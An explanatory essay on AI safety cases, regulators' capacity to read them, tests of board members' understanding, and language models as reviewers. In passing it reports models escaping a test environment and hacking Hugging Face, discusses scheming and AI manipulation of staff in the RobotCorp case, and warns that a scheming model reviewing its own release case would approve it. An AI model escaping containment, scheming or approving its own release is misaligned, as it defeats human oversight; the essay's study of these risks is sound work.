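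The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, had found the office very cooperative before it gained enforcement powers.

Officials also need to know when to ask. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Under the code, a serious incident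 can be grounds for updating a model report, but the office depends on the company or someone else to disclose it.

The code also calls for a board or similar body to oversee how the company manages systemic risk, and for someone to give that body assurance that the measures are adequate. The code's signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys which find that staff understand the company's safety framework. Such a survey would measure only what staff say about their own understanding, and the list includes no comparable check on directors.

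### American laws on publication, audits and early access

California instead relied mainly on publication. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, recommended that the state "trust but verify". It favoured public information about models, whistleblower protection, outside evaluations and a system for reporting harm. SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes several of these measures. It also requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new frontier model.

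New York's RAISE Act will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

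A published safety framework describes how a company intends to manage risk across all its models, while a safety case argues that one model is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues add that a safety case must show that the company followed its framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. A state official can confirm that a framework exists without learning whether any particular model is safe. The Illinois audits could go further, but if the auditors check only whether companies followed their own procedures, they will repeat the fault that Haddon-Cave found in audits of military safety cases.

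At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to leading models. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

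The federal government may therefore have more practical power over a release than any state. But outsiders cannot judge how well it understands the models, because in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Officials with access to a model can test what it does, but they still need a safety argument that gives them reasons to think their tests cover the dangers that matter.

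### Whether the AI Office has enough skilled readers

Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen replied that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The headcount doesn't show whether the staff can judge a company's argument, and experts in cybersecurity may also need help with claims about biological weapons.

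Other counts differ slightly. Stan's July article gave the unit 36 people, perhaps because of staff changes or a different way of counting. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the two units responsible for compliance and for the risks of advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. The think tank Pour Demain considered the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

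The EU AI Office has had difficulty recruiting. When Transformer published *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the office had attracted specialists from Google and the UK AI Security Institute but had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Mätzler reports that it has since appointed an adviser. Buhl and colleagues had warned that regulators might have to offer unusually high salaries to compete with private companies.

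A rough calculation suggests how much reading the unit might face. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Suppose each company submits two reports a year, each report covers four major risks, and each risk needs the four person-months that outsiders spent on DeepMind's scheming case. Fifteen companies would create 480 person-months of work a year (15 × 2 × 4 × 4), enough for 40 full-time staff, while five companies would create enough for about 13.

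The true figure could be much lower, because the AI Office can demand information that DeepMind's reviewers had to reconstruct, and many updates will be minor. It could also be higher, since a company may release several models a year. The unit also has other work. Still, the calculation suggests that the current staff could carefully review the most important reports, but probably not all of them.

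Even when a well-staffed unit has specialists to read a report, the senior officials who decide whether to restrict a model will probably depend on a summary, as company boards do.

### Whether success elsewhere would carry over to AI

Much of the enthusiasm for AI safety cases comes from the use of safety cases in nuclear power, aviation and similar industries. As Feakins and colleagues describe it, the reasoning is that safety-critical industries have used safety cases, their techniques can carry over to frontier AI, and so frontier AI developers should use safety cases too. They agree with the conclusion but argue that the reasoning fails if the techniques do not carry over. In their view, most AI safety cases keep the name and the diagrams but leave out much of the engineering process behind the argument.

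They illustrate the difference with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design to reduce danger, not just because the aircraft did not crash in tests. AI safety cases mostly begin with a finished model and rest on the claim that tests found nothing seriously wrong. They contain little about earlier decisions, such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data, or whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot follow. A regulator who reads such a case may learn that the model passed its tests but not whether anyone tried to make it safe before testing.

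Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative in GSN. For each danger, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons, the argument covers controls during development, at release and afterwards. The diagram has placeholders such as "X%" where results should go, so it shows how a developer could organise the evidence, but not whether anyone could collect enough of it.

The criticism fits some proposals better than others. Buhl and colleagues had described the safety case as a living document. They wanted developers to sketch the argument while planning the model, use the sketch to choose safeguards, and check after release that the safeguards worked as well as claimed. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but find the discussion too brief.

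They also overstate how much the proposal depends on other industries. Buhl and colleagues give separate reasons for using safety cases, such as that writing down an argument makes its gaps easier to find. Greenwell and colleagues' findings support this, and it could also be true for AI even if few engineering techniques carried over from those industries.

The reasoning is also weak at its first step, because the use of safety cases in other industries does not show that they work there. Buhl and colleagues accept that there is little evidence that they do. Unlike nuclear regulation, the laws on AI do not yet combine a structured argument, a specialist reader and approval before release, so the nuclear industry's experience may be a poor guide to what those laws will achieve.

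### Whether arguing for safety distorts the evidence

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, has a more basic objection. He thinks writing safety cases would have bad "epistemic effects", because researchers would reason worse if they were trying to argue that a model is safe. He would rather they concentrated on collecting evidence. Leveson makes a similar criticism of safety cases in engineering, but Greenblatt's also applies to the people who choose and run the tests, as well as those who write the argument.

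He also worries about tests that a company would include in a safety case if the results were good but that would not change anyone's plans if the results were bad. A board or regulator could guard against this by asking, before a test, what the company will do if the model fails. If the company would release the model anyway, a pass should not count as a reason to release it.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's objection applies to AI safety cases as people currently write them. In a proper safety case, they say, engineers start by identifying hazards and collect evidence about them throughout development. This describes the ideal well, but the Nimrod safety case also listed hazards, and the people who wrote it still assumed the aircraft was safe. Buhl and colleagues would rely more on the reviewer, or on a third party who writes an opposing case for the regulator.

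Joshua Clymer, who led an influential early paper on AI safety cases, reports the opposite effect on his own thinking. Working on safety cases made him consider failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen once millions of people use a model. He expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking among researchers. His experience and Greenblatt's worry could both be accurate, since a researcher exploring what a safety case would need is in a different position from an employee whose company wants to release a model next week. Neither compares researchers who write safety cases with researchers who do not.

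### How much priority experts give to safety cases

An informal survey asked researchers whether safety cases should be a major focus of AI governance work. Only Clymer and one anonymous expert replied by email, and the organiser took the other views from published writing, so the results show the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

The anonymous expert thought the answer was probably yes, because developers who want to release a potentially unsafe system should have to explain why it is safe enough. Clymer prefers risk reports for now because he thinks safety cases take more work and would restrict development more, which makes them harder to pass into law. He advised people in the United States to avoid the term "safety case" because it is associated with slow nuclear regulation. Greenblatt also favours risk reports, partly because he doubts that companies will be able to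 make strong safety cases if AI advances quickly. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, thinks researchers spend too much time on methods that companies would adopt only under strong political pressure.

These views fit the laws passed so far, which mostly require companies to disclose risks and do not make release depend on a convincing argument. None of the survey's six questions covered whether boards or officials would understand a safety case.

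## Testing the decision-maker and using AI to review the argument

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues proposed checking the decision-maker's understanding of a safety case as well as the document itself. Before approving a system, the decision-maker would write down what they do and do not understand, and answer test questions to support that statement.

### Four things to understand

The method divides what a decision-maker has to understand into four parts. Applied to Model M, they lead to questions like these:

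| What the person has to understand | A question for Model M's board |
|---|---|
| The safety justification | Why do the test results support the claim that Model M gives a novice no substantial help? |
| The system in its setting | Who will use which version, and who watches for misuse? |
| The decision | What happens if approval turns out to be a mistake, and can the company reverse it? |
| The framing of the decision | Why choose between release and delay, and not consider release to a few vetted customers? |

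A board could understand the first three perfectly and still answer the wrong question, so Barrett and colleagues treat the right framing as a precondition for the other three.

For each part, the decision-maker has to show five abilities:

- Reason: trace why the main claims follow from the evidence.
- Explain: retell the argument in their own words to somebody who will challenge it.
- Predict: say what would happen to the argument if, for example, a test result proved unreliable.
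- Challenge: come up with plausible defeaters.
- Revise: say how the case would have to change to support the decision, and whether that is feasible.

The decision-maker's answers support a personal understanding statement, which is structured like a small safety case. Its top claim is that the decision-maker understands enough to make this decision. For each part of the argument, they state whether they could defend it themselves or are trusting someone else. They can rely on trust if they know what that part contributes and give reasons for trusting whoever produced it.

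The statement also lists what the person does not understand, how poorly they understand it, and whether the decision depends on it. A director does not need to know how a model works internally if the decision depends only on its test results. If the decision does depend on something the director does not understand, the director has to learn it, justify trusting someone who understands it, or decline to decide. Such a statement is much more informative than a signature. To complete one, QinetiQ's signatory on the Nimrod safety case would have had to either lie or admit to not having read the reports.

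### Simplifications that are true enough

Decision-makers also have to recognise where an argument simplifies the facts. Barrett and colleagues use the term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is true enough for the decision, though not literally true, and that makes the important features easier to see. For example, an engineer calculating how far a robot's arm can reach may treat the arm as perfectly rigid. A real arm bends by a few millimetres, which does not matter if the nearest worker stands half a metre away. The same simplification could be dangerous for a robot that performs eye surgery.

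Treating the arm as rigid is acceptable because engineers know roughly how large the error is. The team examined four possible felicitous falsehoods (simplifications that are untrue but accurate enough to use) in an argument about AI, and none qualified. One assumed that an AI system's ability to act covertly was equivalent to a human employee's. The team recorded this assumption as a defeater, a reason to doubt the argument, because nobody knew whether the difference between the two was small enough to ignore.

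### One question, answered twice

The team tried the method on a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in car factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants to use an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots. Its top claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

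The team began with Google DeepMind's scheming safety case, found that it could not support this claim, and added two kinds of protection. Checks on the agent's code would stop harmful changes from entering the product. Physical limits on the robots would prevent injuries even if bad code got through.

In the paper, the decision-maker is RobotCorp's head of product development. Suppose instead that the test is for Clara, a board member who has never written software. In one of the prediction questions, the only change is that RobotCorp installs a new version of the model during the three months. Before she sees the expert's answer, Clara has to write down which claims this change weakens.

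She might write: "None, because the top claim covers updates." That is a natural reading of the top claim, but it is wrong. Further down, the case limits the claim about code checks to a particular version of the model, with particular software around it and particular permissions. A good answer would be:

- The evidence that the checks catch harmful code does not apply to the new version until RobotCorp repeats the tests.
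- Until then, the new version may propose code but must not add it to the product. If it has already done so, the top claim has lost part of its support.
- The physical limits still work, because they do not depend on the code being correct.
- The old version's code is still in robots that customers have bought, and the update does not remove it.

Clara could give this answer without knowing any programming. A director who can give it would probably also ask which version of Model M the February test covered.

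The test's scoring needs more work than its question. In one part of the paper, a person passes once the prediction and the outcome are both recorded, so even Clara's wrong answer would pass. A stricter version elsewhere in the paper has six hidden changes, and at least five predictions must be correct or well reasoned. Any confident mistake goes on the list of things the person does not understand.

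Other tests have clearer pass marks. In one, the decision-maker writes a page about the system for a production-line worker, who must then answer basic questions correctly. In another, they have 90 minutes to find at least two credible new doubts without AI help. In a third, they must find all of a few errors planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are. This test allows false alarms if they argue them well.

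Some of the other tests are too easy to pass. In one, decision-makers say what they would do if they learned that the experts they trusted had not understood a risk either. The decision-makers mark their own answers, so a pass is little better evidence of understanding than a signature.

### A trial with no real decision-makers

Four people with backgrounds that included safety engineering and philosophy ran the trial over 12 weeks, supported by a team leader and by Bloomfield, who had developed the underlying method. They played the parts of expert and decision-maker. Each of the four wrote questions about one of the things to be understood, but nobody took the tests. The trial therefore cannot show whether the questions distinguish people who understand a case from people who only sound as if they do, or whether busy directors would agree to answer them.

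Writing the statements revealed gaps in the team's own understanding. The member responsible for the safety justification claimed to understand it well enough to decide on further investment, but listed three gaps on which that decision depended, including how well the code checks would perform. Another member did not understand at all where the figure of 1 in 10,000 came from, and the case did not derive it. Under the method's rule, neither was ready to decide without filling these gaps or justifying their trust in somebody else. They had spent weeks building the case, so a director who received it as a finished document would probably list many more gaps.

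The team also changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to use the agent to whether to keep paying for the protections and evidence that might later justify using it. When they compared the case with British guidance on employees who betray their organisations, they noticed that the case omitted the possibility of an AI system manipulating staff. Barrett and colleagues credit the method with such changes. But no other team worked on the RobotCorp case without the method, so ordinary hazard analysis might have led to the same discoveries.

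Deferring to others is the hardest problem for boards and ministers. A chief executive may trust the head of technology, who trusts the head of research, who trusts the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the chief executive could show that this trust is justified. They expect that people further from the system may focus on checking whether someone else understands it. That could work if the chief executive questions the engineers directly. If each person only collects a statement from the next, the result will be a chain of signatures like the one on the Nimrod safety case.

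### Language models as reviewers

A board could also have an AI model look for faults in a safety case. *LLMs as Judges*, a study from November 2025, tested four models on four published cases written in GSN. The cases covered a lane-keeping system for cars, a pain-relief pump, a messaging server and part of a self-driving system. The researchers converted each diagram into structured prose and had the models review it against each of the four criteria in the GSN standard. They used three styles of instruction and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

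One researcher rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), after agreeing on guidelines with a senior colleague. The ratings below are for finding reasons the argument might fail, the criterion closest to what a board needs. The models had received step-by-step instructions and a sample review.

| Model | Informative | Free of invented content | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 | 2.15 | 3.0 |
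| GPT-4.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.2 | 2.35 | 3.55 |

The reviews explained themselves very well but were only moderately useful. An expert noticed the difference, but a director might not.

In the pump case, two different claims had the same label, G3. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the claim about giving too much of the drug had no support. Gemini was only partly right, because it reported that both claims lacked support when the one about giving too little had evidence beneath it. All four models sometimes overlooked unfinished claims. They also raised objections about outside documents that the researchers had not given them, which are of little use to engineers who have those documents.

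The models also scored the cases. Their average scores were similar, but they hardly agreed on individual cases. Agreement was measured with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. A board that asked several of these models to score the same case would have learned very little from the scores.

Much more capable models have since replaced all four, so these ratings are a poor guide to how well AI can review a safety case now. Better models would not fix a weakness in the study's design, which is that nobody had a list of the real faults in the four cases and so could not count how many the models found. Researchers could cheaply repeat the study with planted faults and current models.

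Officials will find it hard to keep up with such changes. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an article about the use of AI in American government agencies, warns that lawyers without technical training can hardly test models rigorously and that common beliefs about the models' quality soon go out of date. It recommends procedures to ensure that agency staff review the models' output rigorously.

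### Earlier searches for defeaters

Researchers had already used language models for the narrower task of suggesting defeaters. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) describes a test on 58 statements from a safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The model's suggestions fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had written.

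It is harder to say whether a suggested defeater is any good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed a 2024 study in which two safety experts rated 171 AI-generated defeaters. The experts gave each one 0, 1 or 2 for how well it stated what was wrong, where and why. On the "why" ratings for a car's cruise control, they agreed about 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Both gave high ratings so often that chance alone would have produced 57% agreement, so kappa was slightly negative:

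(0.56 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

On the other ratings kappa was between 0.15 and 0.44, which is still low.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to predict the ratings, using the defeaters on which the experts had agreed. They describe the result as more objective. It may be more consistent, but like Cyra and Górski's formula, it will reproduce the mistakes of the people whose judgments it is based on.

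In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… ..would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini list defeaters for the same engineering project. Each found some that the other missed, so a second model was useful as a second opinion. Neither found the defeater Bloomfield considered most important, although they found its general type. He used the capture-recapture method on the two lists to estimate that the models had found about 40 of roughly 70 defeaters. He called this estimate speculative, partly because models trained on similar data tend to find the same things.

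### Graydon and Lehman's objections

Graydon and Lehman, who work on safety-critical aircraft systems at NASA, doubted that anyone had shown these tools to be effective. They found 14 works on using language models in safety arguments, only eight of which included any test of how well the models did. Some tests were quizzes about notation, with answers available online. Others checked whether a model could reproduce an argument or defeater that people had written, but the examples came from papers the model might have seen in training. Most of these examples were also far smaller than a real safety case.

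Their objections have aged differently:

| Objection | Does it rest on models since surpassed? |
|---|---|
| No study shows that the tools are effective | Partly. The studies used older models, but newer models are even more likely to have seen the published examples |
| Models copy patterns without regard for truth, so they will struggle with unusual cases | Largely. Current models reason far better, though they can still make mistakes |
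| Nobody knows how well people supervise a model's work | No |
| Thinking is the hard part, so a tool that does the typing saves little | Partly. Current models can do much more of the analysis |
| The tools tempt people to take short cuts | No. A better model may be more tempting |
| A good checklist might help people just as much | Partly. The answer depends on how good the model is |

The objection about supervision is the strongest of these. Graydon and Lehman argue that what matters is how well the people and the model perform together, and that checking a model's work is a different task from doing it. A very accurate model could even make supervision harder, because a person who finds nothing wrong in 50 reviews may read the next one less carefully.

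They also say that people cannot automate the thinking. This was easier to accept when models were weaker, and whether it is still true depends on what the thinking is for. If the purpose is to find out whether a system is safe, it hardly matters whether a person or a model finds the fatal flaw. But a model cannot do the thinking for the people responsible when the purpose is for them to understand the system well enough to run it and notice when something changes.

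### Coherent documents that nobody understands

Bloomfield distinguishes two kinds of struggle in writing a safety case: the kind that produces understanding, as when the hospital teams discovered how their colleagues really worked, and the kind that is just effort, such as tracking references through hundreds of pages. AI should remove only the second kind, but a company in a hurry may not distinguish between the two.

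He worries that a safety case written by AI can read coherently when no person understands it. Older models often produced arguments with visible structural weaknesses. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* compared cases generated by GPT-4o with human ones for the same systems, and scored how well the links between claims matched on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.18 for one collection and 0.50 for another. The original collections of AI-written cases did not include the links, so the researchers had GPT-4o add them separately, which may have lowered the scores. A stronger model would probably connect the claims better, which would make the document more convincing without improving its owner's understanding.

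AI can also lose small but important details. Bloomfield had Gemini translate 285 claims from real safety cases into simple logical statements and back again. For 36 of them (13%), the meaning changed or was partly lost. In one example, Gemini dropped "internal and external" from a claim about abnormal conditions, and an executive summary with the same omission would still read well.

One reason to use AI is that people have time to check only a little of a safety case. A person who spent 15 minutes on each claim in a case with 500 claims would need 125 hours, more than three working weeks. The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case took four person-months and covered one argument about one danger. An AI model could do what no board could pay people to do for every release: check every claim, compare the date of every test with the version it covered, start again whenever the developer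 changed the case, and answer a director's follow-up questions for as long as the director wanted.

Bloomfield suggests that AI could act as a colleague in the search for defeaters, and he found that the exchange helped his own understanding. But he also found it "somewhat addictive". The models produced so many doubts that the important ones could get lost, and dealing with them all could take the place of actual thinking.

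Even an excellent AI reviewer is limited by the information it receives. A model reading the Nimrod documents could have counted the open hazards in seconds, but it would have needed maintenance records or photographs to discover that the aircraft had no fire suppression system in the compartment.

### What each side predicts

The two positions lead to different predictions, which researchers could test with questions like Clara's.

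If Bloomfield's concern is right, people who let AI write most of a safety case will get ratings from reviewers as high as anyone else's. But without AI help, they will be worse than people who wrote their own at explaining the case, predicting the effect of a change and finding planted errors. The gap should grow as models improve, because they will have less to correct and so less reason to think about the argument.

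If the supporters of AI assistance are right, readers with an AI reviewer will find more planted faults than readers without one, and will not wrongly reject more of the sound steps. The advantage should be largest in long cases, where people can check only a sample of the argument.

Both predictions could come true, since one is about authors and the other about readers. An experiment could test them together by having some teams write with AI and others without, then giving half the readers of each case an AI reviewer. The result would be hardest to interpret if readers with AI caught more faults but could not explain them afterwards. That might be acceptable for a single decision about release, but it would be less so for a board that also has to notice, six months later, that the reasons for its approval no longer apply.

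The result would also depend on whether the AI reviewer is independent of the author. In the RobotCorp case, a checking tool that the coding agent helped to build does not count as an independent check, because it may miss the same errors as the agent. The same reasoning applies when a model reviews a safety case it wrote, and even more strongly when a developer has a model review the case for that model's own release, since a scheming model would have a reason to approve it.

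RobotCorp's reviewers would also read a code change before seeing the agent's explanation of it. Directors could similarly write down their own doubts about the safety case before reading the AI's review, since persuasive advisers can mislead people who hear from them first. To find out how much the AI reviewer misses, the company's safety staff could plant a few known faults in a copy of the case and count how many it reports.
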